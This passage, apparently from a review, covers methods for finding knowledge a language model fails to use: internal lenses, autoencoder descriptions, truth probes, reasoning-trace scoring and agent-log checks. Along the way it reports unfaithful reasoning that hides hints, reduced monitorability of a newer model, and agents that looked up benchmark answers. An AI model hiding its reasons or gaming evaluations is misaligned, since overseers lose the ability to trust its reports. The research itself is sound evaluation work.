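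*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the lens research, says the company invited comments from outside experts. One public review came from an interpretability researcher whose team had reproduced several of the results on an open Qwen model. The reviewer found the lens about as useful as sparse autoencoders, an older method that learns its own dictionary of directions, and easier to use. The reviewer thought it was clearly good for suggesting hypotheses about why a model did something odd, but less good for confirming them. He or she also expected the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there, and asked for data on how often this happens.

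That assessment seems right. The lens is most useful in cases like the fabricated search results, where the reply alone gave little reason to suspect that the model had identified a prompt injection. Once someone suspects this, other methods can test it.

### Describing a hidden state in sentences

A lens can show only concepts that fit in one token, not how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight", for example, could belong to many different thoughts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to write whole descriptions instead.

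The method uses two copies of the model under study. The describer receives one hidden state in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The rebuilder sees only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct the hidden state. Training adjusts both to reduce the error:

error = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*D*(*h*))‖²

where *D* is the describer and *R* the rebuilder. The idea is that a description from which the numbers can be rebuilt must contain much of the information in them. The describer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer.

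Nothing in this error requires the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments without preparation, some runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of text passages written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty that keeps the describer's writing from drifting too far. They measure success as

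variance explained = 1 − error / (error from always guessing the average hidden state)

This was 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what a constant guess would give.

Good reconstruction could come from a private code between the two copies. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. On five tests with known answers, such as traits of a user that the context implies, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only a little (from 83% to 86% on one). A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests can't show that the descriptions add anything to a careful reading of the prompt.

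The descriptions also contain invented details. For a passage on Korean history, one gave a chronicle a title that the passage never used. False claims about the text were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable for checking individual claims. These checks all apply to claims about the input text, and nobody can check a claim about what the model was planning in the same way. A plausible invention about a plan would also be much harder to notice than a wrong book title.

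Editing a description allows a causal test. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed a hidden state from each version of the description, and added the difference between the two to the model's own hidden state. About half the completions then rhymed on "mouse" or "house". In another test, a system prompt hinted that even numbers earned a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description brought back odd numbers more effectively than a random change to the hidden state did. The edit did not include the word "odd", so it must have worked through the model's treatment of the reward.

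In the same audit, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that the testers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. The researchers then found evidence for this hypothesis by tracing which internal features contributed to the answer.

In a comparison by Gurnee and colleagues, an automated investigator judged 18 claims about six transcripts using either lens words or descriptions. It did about as well with lens words as with descriptions on four transcripts, and clearly worse on two. The comparison is biased towards descriptions because most of the answers counted as correct came from them.

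### Searching for a direction that behaves like truth

Burns and colleagues' unsupervised method, introduced at the start as one origin of the hidden-knowledge claim, relies on logical consistency instead of words. Each question appears twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The method subtracts the average hidden state of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for "no", so that the final word alone gives nothing away. It then fits a probe that minimises

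[*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂)]² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the probe's score for the "yes" version and *p*₂ its score for the "no" version. The first term is small when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second penalises a probe that avoids commitment. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give 1.13.

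Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the method doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true". A few labelled questions can resolve this.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues raised a more serious objection in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). A probe can satisfy both conditions perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal. If it scores the pair 1 and 0 when the property is present, and 0 and 1 when it is absent, its total loss is exactly zero, even though the scores have nothing to do with truth.

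The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe could find such a property in a real model, so the researchers tested whether one would. They randomly added "banana" or "shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews, and the method often sorted the reviews by the added word rather than by whether they were positive. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the method tended to find Alice's opinion. The method finds a prominent feature that divides the questions in two. On a plain set of questions, that feature may well be truth, which would explain the original results.

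An evaluator can repeat this test on a benchmark by adding an irrelevant word or a stated opinion to a random half of the items. If the predictions follow the addition, the direction does not measure the model's knowledge of the answer. If they don't, the predictions could still depend on some other feature, so the evaluator also needs questions with known answers for which truth and the other likely features would give different predictions.

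### From a reading to evidence about a benchmark item

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, used the Jacobian lens to check whether a model that repeats a falsehood still represents the truth, which an evaluator needs to know. They gave Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, a false version of each of 25 facts, presented in five ways. The model went along with 18 of the 25 falsehoods when the prompt took them for granted and asked about something else, but with between one and four when the prompt stated the falsehood and then asked for the truth. When the model repeated a falsehood, they called the truth "suppressed" if the right word ranked near the top of the lens output and "not represented" if it was missing from the top ranks.

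They then removed the false word's direction during the reply, which restored the right answer in 11 of 25 suppressed cases. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true word's direction restored none. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 27% and 63%. Removing the false word's direction also makes the model less likely to say that word, so the right answer may have appeared only because it was the next most likely output. Blocking the false word from the output would test this without access to hidden states.

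Davide and Collovà also removed the direction of a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with 77% accuracy, but this recovered no answers. They conclude that the probe's direction plays no causal role. That conclusion is too strong, because there is no reason to expect that erasing the difference between true and false would move a model towards the true answer.

A stricter version would fix the tokens, layers and cut-off before anyone looks at the readings. The top ten words at 15 layers for each of 200 tokens make 30,000 entries, and a relevant word will often appear among them. Word associations make this more likely. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens readings already included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". The right answer to a question about sea animals could appear in the same way, along with the wrong ones.

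The evaluator should therefore score all the plausible answers, right and wrong, and use the measure K to compare the lens's ranking with the output's. When a multiple-choice question's options appear in the prompt, the lens may just reproduce them. Asking the question without its options avoids this. Answers longer than one token need either an extended lens or written descriptions.

If the lens ranks the answers better than the output does, an intervention can test whether the model could use the information. As with probes, pushing the hidden state towards the right answer proves little by itself, because the push can make the model give an answer it did not already hold. When researchers replaced "soccer" with "rugby" inside a model that had silently picked soccer, it named rugby. The evaluator can instead repeat the steering test used for probes, pushing towards whichever answer the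 lens ranks first, with an equal push towards another plausible answer as the control. The evaluator needs the answer key only at the end, to count the wrong answers that steering corrected and the right answers it spoiled.

Questions with an unspoken step allow a more precise diagnosis. Suppose a model answers "6" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and "spider" is the top word in the lens reading. The evaluator could replace "spider" with "dog" in the model's internal representation. If the answer changes to 4, the later layers do use the word, and the fault probably lies in the step from spiders to eight legs. If the answer stays at 6, the word may be readable but unused, like "Spanish" when the model continued the passage. However, about 30% of these swaps failed on such questions even in the larger Claude models, so a single unchanged answer is weak evidence. The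 evaluator would need to run the test on many similar questions.

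## Scoring written reasoning for correct answers that were abandoned

A model's written reasoning sometimes contains a correct answer that the final reply leaves out. An evaluator needs only the reasoning trace and the answer key to look for these answers, not the model's weights or output probabilities. An answer in the trace is better evidence of usable information than one recovered by a probe or a lens, because the model has already put it into words. The main difficulty is deciding when a trace has reached the answer.

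### Splitting a trace into lines of thought

The evaluator splits the reasoning trace wherever the model changes its approach, then judges whether each part would lead to the right answer if the model continued it. For the first part that would, the evaluator records where it ends and what happened next. The model may have switched to another approach, rejected the result for a stated reason or run out of tokens.

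Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, looked for abandoned correct thoughts in responses from three early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and two versions of DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from mathematics competitions and from GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. To divide each response into thoughts, a Llama model searched for phrases such as "alternatively" and decided whether each one marked a real change of approach. Two judge models were given each thought with the question and the correct answer, and rated their confidence that the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either judge gave it the top rating.

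By this measure, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. In one example, the model set up a problem about two ellipses correctly in its first 411 tokens, dropped the approach, wrote about 7,270 more tokens and ended with a guess. The researchers summarise such cases with an underthinking score:

score = average over wrong responses of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought / all tokens)

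The ellipse response scores 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95, and a response with no correct thought scores 0. The average depends on both how often a correct thought appears and how early, so an evaluator should report the two separately.

The judges' mistakes could produce much of the 70%. Wang and colleagues tested the judges on 90 final thoughts that were known to be right or wrong, and the judges accepted 29 of the 35 right ones and 10 of the 55 wrong ones. If these errors were independent, a response with *n* wrong thoughts and no right ones would still have this chance of containing an accepted thought:

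1 − (45/55)ⁿ

If a judge accepts 18% of wrong thoughts and its errors are independent, it has a 70% chance of accepting at least one of six wrong thoughts. The ellipse response had 25 thoughts. Errors within one response are probably related, which would lower the 70% figure, but the same problem affects the study's finding that the judges accepted over 10% of the thoughts in more than half of the wrong responses. A judge with an 18% error rate would often accept that many even if every thought were wrong.

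Sampling continuations avoids the need for a judge. The evaluator cuts the trace after each thought, has the model finish it several times, and compares the share of correct answers with the share the model gets when starting from the question alone. If the model solves a question in 60% of fresh attempts and in 60% of continuations from a given thought, that thought has not improved its chance of answering correctly.

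Wang and colleagues also tested whether staying with a thought helps. During the first 600 tokens of each thought, they subtracted 3 from the logits of words such as "alternatively", which divides the odds of each word by about 20. Accuracy for QwQ-32B-Preview rose from 38.3% to 44.1% on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, but only from 57.6% to 59.1% on GPQA Diamond and from 83.1% to 83.7% on the hardest MATH500 problems. Although the penalty also keeps the model on bad approaches, the small gains suggest that most abandoned thoughts were not about to reach a right answer.

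### Counting only complete solutions

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test on Qwen3-8B. The model worked on logic-grid puzzles, planned sequences of actions, and played the 24 Game, where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers using arithmetic. A language model labelled each reasoning step by what it did, such as deriving or rejecting a result. A program then rebuilt the state of the solution after every step and checked it against the rules of the task.

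A complete correct solution appeared at some point in 17.3% of failing runs on logic puzzles, 30.8% on the 24 Game and 14.8% on planning. Failing runs include those that hit the token limit, which about nine in ten failing logic-puzzle runs did. From the study's breakdown of how the runs with a correct solution ended, one can calculate that the model reached a correct solution and then gave a wrong answer in about 2% of failing runs on logic puzzles, 17% on the 24 Game and 11% on planning. In 15% of the failing logic-puzzle runs with a correct solution, the model settled on that solution and the run still failed, which suggests that the token limit or the answer format caused the failure.

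A third method is to prompt the model for its answer at intervals during its reasoning. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) copied the run every 512 tokens, closed the reasoning in the copy and prompted it for an answer, while the original continued. They ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model eight times on each of 367 mathematics problems. In 100 of the 2,936 runs (3.4%), the model had a correct answer within the first 2,048 tokens but ended with a wrong one.

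| Study | What counts | Who or what decides | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A thought that could lead to the answer | Two models that see the answer | Over 70% of wrong responses |
| Li and colleagues | A complete correct solution | A program, from steps labelled by a model | 15–31% of wrong or unfinished runs |
| Li and colleagues | The same, followed by a wrong answer | The same program | 2–17% of wrong or unfinished runs |
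| Zhou and colleagues | A right answer on request, then a wrong final one | The answer key | 3.4% of all runs |

These figures are compatible because they count different things. A good first step on a hard problem is much more common than a finished solution, and the last row includes runs that ended correctly. On OlympiadBench, a harder set where about half the runs ended wrong, 3.8% of all runs reached a right answer and then abandoned it, which is about 7% of the wrong runs. The models and tasks also differ, so the gap between 70% and 31% can't be attributed to the definition alone.

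The stricter counts are the better guide to what a model could do. Human reviewers in the *ARBOR* study agreed with 77% of the flags for abandoning a complete correct solution, but with only 32% of the flags for abandoning an approach that could still have worked. The reviewers often could not tell from the text whether the abandoned approach could still have succeeded.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the model lost by abandoning right answers. They took 379 places where the model held a right answer, regardless of how the run had ended, and continued the run four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the places all four continuations kept the answer. At the 12 places whose original run had ended wrong, new continuations kept the answer only 48% of the time, so the losses cluster in a few problems. Even stopping every run at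 its best moment, which requires knowing the answers, would raise accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points for this model and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

A model that gives one wrong answer when asked has not necessarily abandoned the right one. At 90 of these points, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence with a claim that there was a mistake and a wrong answer. The model answered correctly in only 32.2% of cases when asked immediately afterwards, but 93.6% of the runs ended correctly when it continued reasoning.

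Falling accuracy in longer runs is not evidence of abandonment either. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the smaller model's unfinished runs fell by 8.3 points. Runs still unfinished at 4,096 tokens improved by 8.5 points, but runs on easy problems had finished and dropped out of the average, which lowered it by 16.8 points.

On multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can follow the options' scores instead. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) takes image questions that a model got wrong and scores every option at five points in the reasoning. At the start, the right option averages 0.285 and the wrong one 0.268, but the wrong one overtakes it within the first quarter of the reasoning. A lead that small is weak evidence that the model had the answer before it began to reason.

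### Doubts that do not reach the answer

The unused information can also be a warning that a question cannot be solved. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from 582 school mathematics problems and wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" The right response is to point out the missing information. GPT-4o checked each reasoning step three times for doubt that the question could be solved, and the majority result counted.

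| Model | Doubted, school problems | Declined, school problems | Doubted, formulas | Declined, formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 16.5% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B trained on R1's reasoning | 83.3% | 24.6% | 100% | 42.0% |
| s1.1-32B | 100% | 16.0% | 100% | 18.0% |

QwQ-32B expressed doubt about all 50 formulas but declined none. When asked only for the value of *a*, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for thousands of tokens and answered 2.

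A model that doubted every question would also score 100%, so the doubt rate needs to be compared with the rate on the original, solvable problems. Errors in judging that build up over a long trace are a less likely explanation here, because the first doubt on the school problems came at about the second to fourth step, in responses that averaged more than 50 steps.

The models could evidently have declined more often. A standard version of Qwen2.5 32B, without long reasoning, declined 44.0% of the school problems, compared with 24.6% for the version trained on R1's reasoning. But the definition of declining is strict, so a reply that names the missing number, assumes a value and calculates an answer would count as a failure, although a user might find it helpful. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

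### Right answers that appear by chance

Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is C, and the model's reasoning trace discusses A, B, C and D before the model chooses B. A search for C will find it in this trace and in any other that covers all the options, even if the model has no knowledge of the subject. If a model instead compares its final choice with one other option picked at random, the right answer will still appear in a third of its wrong responses.

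Scorers can exclude mere mentions by counting an answer only if the model derives or endorses it in the trace. "C would follow because the pressure doubles, so C looks right" counts, while "C is another possibility" does not. *TuringSpace* (2026), which tests models on interactive visual puzzles, requires the reasoning to reach the correct answer or most of the solution and support it with an observation or a computation. In 36 attempts, models met this standard and then rejected the solution. In 86% of these attempts, they made up an observation.

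*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) uses a looser rule and leaves the decision to a judge, GPT-5. The judge sorts wrong responses into four types of error, and its prompt requires the label "overthinking" whenever the tested model "finds" the correct answer at any point without committing to it. If GPT-5 counted a passing mention as finding the answer, it would overcount overthinking and, because this rule takes priority, undercount errors of logic and arithmetic.

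As a further check on each wrong response, the evaluator applies the same rule to every option that the model did not choose. If the model endorses and then drops the right answer in 30 of 100 traces, and each of the other unchosen options in 25, most of the 30 reflect indecision. If it did so with each of the other options in only 5, that would be good evidence that it had favoured the right answer for a reason. For open questions, the evaluator can use plausible wrong answers from other samples in this comparison.

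### Grading every step

A process check can show where the reasoning first went wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) helped establish this approach, using human labels for individual steps to train a grader. Developers call such a grader a process reward model because they also use its scores as rewards in training.

Human labels are expensive, so many later graders were trained on sampled continuations, with each step labelled by how often the model reached the right answer from there. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this measures whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. The former may be more useful for finding unused knowledge, but an evaluator has to know which of the two a grader was trained to judge.

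ProcessBench, the usual test, asks a grader to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on flawed solutions, *a*, and on fully correct ones, *b*:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A grader that approves everything scores 0. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), graders trained on sampled continuations averaged only 27.7 out of 100. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) finds that a grader trained with large-scale step labels still performs best overall.

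Graders make larger errors on harder mathematics. For *Hard2Verify*, experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The best trained grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 37.3 on this set, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench, while GPT-5 scored 69.7 as a judge. On single steps, the trained grader's balanced accuracy was 55.8%, where guessing scores 50%. Together with its F1 on the same steps, this implies that it approved about 90% of the correct steps and caught about 22% of the wrong ones. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker graders generally marked nearly every step as correct. Such a grader would report sound but abandoned reasoning in almost any trace.

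Graders can also fail outside mathematics. In the *ARBOR* study, a smaller model from the same Qwen family graded steps in puzzles and plans, and reviewers confirmed only 9% of the steps it flagged as errors. The grader also found only 9% of the errors that reviewers confirmed, partly because Li and colleagues let it flag only the lowest-scoring 1 to 2% of steps.

In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in general-purpose judges. Models given wrong reasoning were substantially worse at judging whether it solved the question correctly than at solving the same questions from scratch. They had been told not to solve the question themselves, which ruled out the most obvious way to check. The study tested the two models that Wang and colleagues used as judges, among others, but Wang and colleagues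 gave their judges the answer key. An evaluator should therefore measure a judge's errors on hand-labelled thoughts from the same task, as Wang and colleagues did, and include enough wrong thoughts to estimate how often the judge approves them.

### When the text leaves out what drives the answer

If the model writes a complete solution in its trace, that is evidence of knowledge even if the solution had no influence on the final answer. But the trace may not give the real reason the model dropped the solution, and a trace without the right answer does not show that the model didn't know it.

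Models sometimes correct errors without writing the correction down. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes multi-step mathematics in which the reasoning contains a mistake but the final answer is right. The model might ignore the faulty text and solve the problem again. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this explanation by removing the question and leaving only the corrupted reasoning. Models, especially larger ones, still produced right answers, so part of the correction must happen outside the text.

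A stated answer can also influence a model more than the correct steps before it. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model received a correct chain of reasoning that ended with a wrong answer. It repeated the wrong answer in 63% of 500 trials and gave the right one in 28%. A model that judges traces may be influenced the same way, so it is safer to remove the final answer before asking it whether the steps were sound.

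Researchers most often test whether written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites earlier results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher rates for 12 models with open weights or public reasoning, from 39.7% to 89.9%, with 69.7% overall.

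DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases in the newer study, nearly twice the earlier figure for the same model, so the result depends heavily on how researchers run the test. One likely cause of the difference is how the responses were judged. Within *Lie to Me*, a second grading method lowered one model's rate from 81.0% to 71.9% and raised another's from 84.9% to 94.7%. Hint tests can also overstate the problem, since a model's reasoning may reflect its use of a hint without naming the hint.

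Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model could answer "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and give reasoning to support each answer. Its own experiments on ordinary prompts also found reasoning that omitted important parts of the model's decision.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that written reasoning can be informative enough for most practical purposes, even though it does not represent a model's full computation. Its informativeness varies between models and can decline. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to Fortune (2026), part of Astra's network runs in a loop, and some of its reasoning steps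 never appear in the written text. An evaluator can still count the solutions in such a model's trace, but the count is a less reliable indication of how many the model reached.

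## Scoring agent logs for information found and ignored

An agent's log records each command and its output, what the model wrote while reasoning, and what the agent did next. An evaluator can use it to check whether useful outside information reached the agent and, if so, whether the agent acted on it. This works best when the evaluator has planted the information, because its value is then known in advance.

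### Planting a solution where the agent will see it

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) added complete solutions to three agent benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, agents do varied tasks on a Linux command line, and in SWE-Bench Verified, they fix reported bugs in real software. For both, the researchers put a script called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, agents do everyday tasks, such as messaging friends, in simulated apps. There the researchers added a command called "solution", described in its help text as returning the complete solution to the task.

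The researchers checked each run for three events. Discovery means the planted file or command appeared in output the agent received. Interaction means the agent then named it in a command, for example to read or run the file. A pass means the run met the benchmark's usual test. They ran each task ten times and applied the pass@k formula from the section on repeated sampling to all three events, averaging over tasks. Discovery@k is the chance that the agent sees the solution in at least one of *k* runs, and interaction@k is the chance that it uses the solution in at least one. The results below are for *k* = 1, so each is the share of runs in which the event occurred.

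Recording the events separately splits up failures that an outcome score would lump together.

| | Run failed | Run passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Never saw the solution** | Search failure | Solved without help |
| **Saw it but did not use it** | Unused information | Did not need it, or got lucky |
| **Used it** | Failed to carry it out | Ordinary success |

On the two benchmarks with files, discovery often means only that the agent saw the file's name in a directory listing. In those cases, an agent that moved on had ignored a lead without seeing the solution itself. Interaction includes reading a file and running it. Evaluators repeating the test could record opening the file and following its contents as separate events.

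### How often agents used what they saw

The three models were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning fine-tuned on terminal tasks. The fifth column is calculated from the third and fourth, assuming that agents used only what they had seen.

| Benchmark | Model | Saw it | Used it | Used it after seeing it | Pass rate, without and with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
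| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 45.7% | 44.5%, 55.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63.5% | 44.6%, 62.0% |
| | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63.1% | 28.0%, 45.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 17.7% | 45.9%, 46.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 63.1%, 63.5% |
| | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 15.7% | Not reported, 42.2% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 40.5%, 43.1% |
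| | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 63.3%, 62.3% |
| | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 6.9% | 34.7%, 34.5% |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents usually ignore the solutions they discover. That is true on SWE-Bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench two of the three models used the solution in most of the runs where they saw it.

AppWorld has by far the largest gap between discovery and use. The command appeared in 97.54% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, and the model used it in 0.53%. The discovery rate is high partly because the prompt told agents to open the help page first. In one run, the model had to message friends who had no Venmo account. It listed the available apps in its reasoning, with "solution" between "simple_note" and "splitwise", and then turned to the phone commands.

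These averages don't show how often the model saw the solution, ignored it and failed in the same run, which is the number an evaluator needs. For gpt-oss-120b on AppWorld, this must have happened in at least 53.9% of runs, because the model failed 56.9% of runs and the runs in which it missed the solution or used it make up at most 3.0% of the total. On Terminal-Bench, the same model's averages are consistent with anything from 0 to 44%. Researchers should report the number of such runs directly.

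The three models date from 2025, so the rates may be different for current agents.

### Tools, reasoning effort and prompts

On SWE-Bench, Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command shell with agents that also had a file-editing tool. They tested both setups in two scaffolds, which are programs that run a model in a loop and pass its commands to the computer. With the editor, gpt-oss-120b used discovered solutions less often. The rate fell from 18.1% to 8.5% in SWE-agent and from 17.7% to 11.4% in Terminus. A fine-tuned Command A model showed the same pattern, with a smaller drop in Terminus.

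The researchers suggest that a dedicated tool triggers a learned routine, so the agent starts editing before it explores its environment. But the editor also raised gpt-oss-120b's pass rate on the ordinary benchmark from 5.8% to 50.8% in SWE-agent. An agent that can fix the bug itself has less need for a ready-made answer, so part of the drop may be unrelated to attention.

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution more often when it reasoned more, in 11.1% of runs at low effort, 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. This is only partly because it saw the solution more often at higher effort. Among runs in which it saw the solution, the share that used it also rose, from 17.7% to 45.7%. On AppWorld, use stayed at or near zero at every effort level.

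The prompt also affected how often the model used the solution. On Terminal-Bench, it did so in 23.1% of runs with a basic prompt, 29.3% when told to explore first, and 37.1% when told to investigate every file it found. The last prompt also gave the best pass rate on the unmodified benchmark, 44.5% compared with 40.0% for the basic prompt. Engländer and colleagues used this prompt for their main Terminal-Bench results, so in many of those runs the agent disobeyed an instruction when it ignored the solution.

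Training on a narrow set of tasks seems to make agents slightly less likely to use information they find. On AppWorld, a model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks passed more often than one fine-tuned on varied terminal tasks (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Three kinds of training data meant to encourage agents to use unexpected information did not raise this rate.

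### Did the agents think it was cheating?

An agent might ignore a planted solution because using it looks like cheating. A low interaction rate would then reflect the agent's judgment about what the user wants, and would be weak evidence of whether the agent can use what it finds.

Engländer and colleagues tested a related explanation, that agents ignore the solution because they suspect a trap. GLM-4.7 classified each run where the agent saw the solution but did not use it into one of five categories, based on the agent's next three turns after every sighting. It found no runs in any benchmark where the agent suspected a trap. The agent preferred its own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs. On SWE-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution in over 96% of them. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned it in 50.0% and mentioned it without acting on it in 44.6%, so the model had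 often registered the file.

This is useful evidence, but it depends on written reasoning, and the hint experiments in the previous section showed that models often leave out what influenced them. None of the five categories was specifically about cheating. GLM-4.7 classified its own runs as well as those of gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers then tried sending gpt-oss-120b a message when the solution first appeared, asking it to reflect on whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Use of the solution rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. Telling the model at the start to find and run the file raised use to 95.0% and the pass rate to 81.7%. That instruction both draws attention to the file and permits its use, so either could explain the increase. The increase after the request to reflect is better evidence that the agents had failed to consider the file, because that request gave no explicit permission.

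When the researchers renamed the file README.md, gpt-oss-120b opened or ran it in 37.5% of runs, almost the same share as when it was called solution.sh. Nothing about a README file suggests that opening it is cheating, so reluctance to cheat probably explains little of the gap on Terminal-Bench. The researchers did not run this test on AppWorld, where the command was always called "solution".

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases where other agents copied fixes from a project's later history or looked up benchmark answers online.

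A proper control would vary permission and attention separately. Researchers would tell one group of agents that they may use anything in the environment, including other people's finished work, but not that any exists. A second group would get a reminder of the same length to consider everything they see, with no mention of permission. If only the permission made agents use the information more often, reluctance would be the better explanation. A third group could get equally useful information that nobody would call cheating, such as a colleague's note naming the faulty function or an AppWorld command with an ordinary name. If agents ignored that just as often, the problem would be in noticing the information or judging its relevance.

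### Checking for required evidence

Most logs contain no planted solution, so the evaluator has to decide in advance what information each task requires. The evaluator can list the documents or tool results that bear on the answer, then run a script on the log to check whether the agent received each one.

In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) built such a checker and tested it on a simulated company with records in nine systems, including chat, email and support tickets. A person reviews the list of required evidence before the checker uses it. In one case, the agent had to say whether someone had created a certain page on a certain date. It answered no. The page existed, but the log showed that the agent had never opened it. Two judge models given only the question and the written answer scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, while the checker scored it 0.

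That agent had failed to find the information. In another case, the agent found a lead but did not follow it. The question was whether an outside contact would have happened without an earlier incident. The agent opened the incident's ticket, which listed a chat thread connecting the two events, but it did not open the thread. It ran one more keyword search, found nothing and concluded that the events were unrelated. Both failures look the same in an outcome score, but fixing the first requires better search, while fixing the second requires better use of what the search returned.

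The judges in the first case had no access to the log, so the comparison does not show how well a judge would do with one. In the overall results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro unexpectedly scored lower with access to the records than without it on questions about causes (0.063 against 0.220) and about whether something had happened (0.359 against 0.487). Poor searches may have misled the model, but the questions or the scoring could also be at fault.

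A checklist can show that a document reached the agent, but to check whether the agent took account of it, the evaluator needs a rule that connects the information to a later action. If a tool reports an authorised refund of $40, for example, a script can check that the agent refunded $40.

Benchmarks often use a different kind of automatic check, which compares the final state of a database with the correct one. This would catch a refund of the wrong amount but miss an agent that refunded the right amount without checking whether the customer was eligible.

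### Judges that read only the reply and judges that read every step

Fixed rules cannot cover everything an agent might do, so evaluators also use language models as judges to read logs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured what these judges miss. Mohammadi copied runs from a script that always handles requests correctly at a simulated customer-support desk, then inserted one mistake into each copy, such as skipping the eligibility check or refunding an amount that the tools had not authorised. The second mistake is a direct example of ignored information. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, with 50 for each of six types of mistake. Four of the types left the agent's final reply unchanged.

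A judge that flags many runs will catch many mistakes by chance. Mohammadi therefore compared each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

paired difference = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

| Checker | What it reads | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | Whole log | 66.7% | 0% | +0.60 |
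| Qwen2.5 14B | Request and reply | 61.3% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Whole log | 85.7% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Whole log | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |

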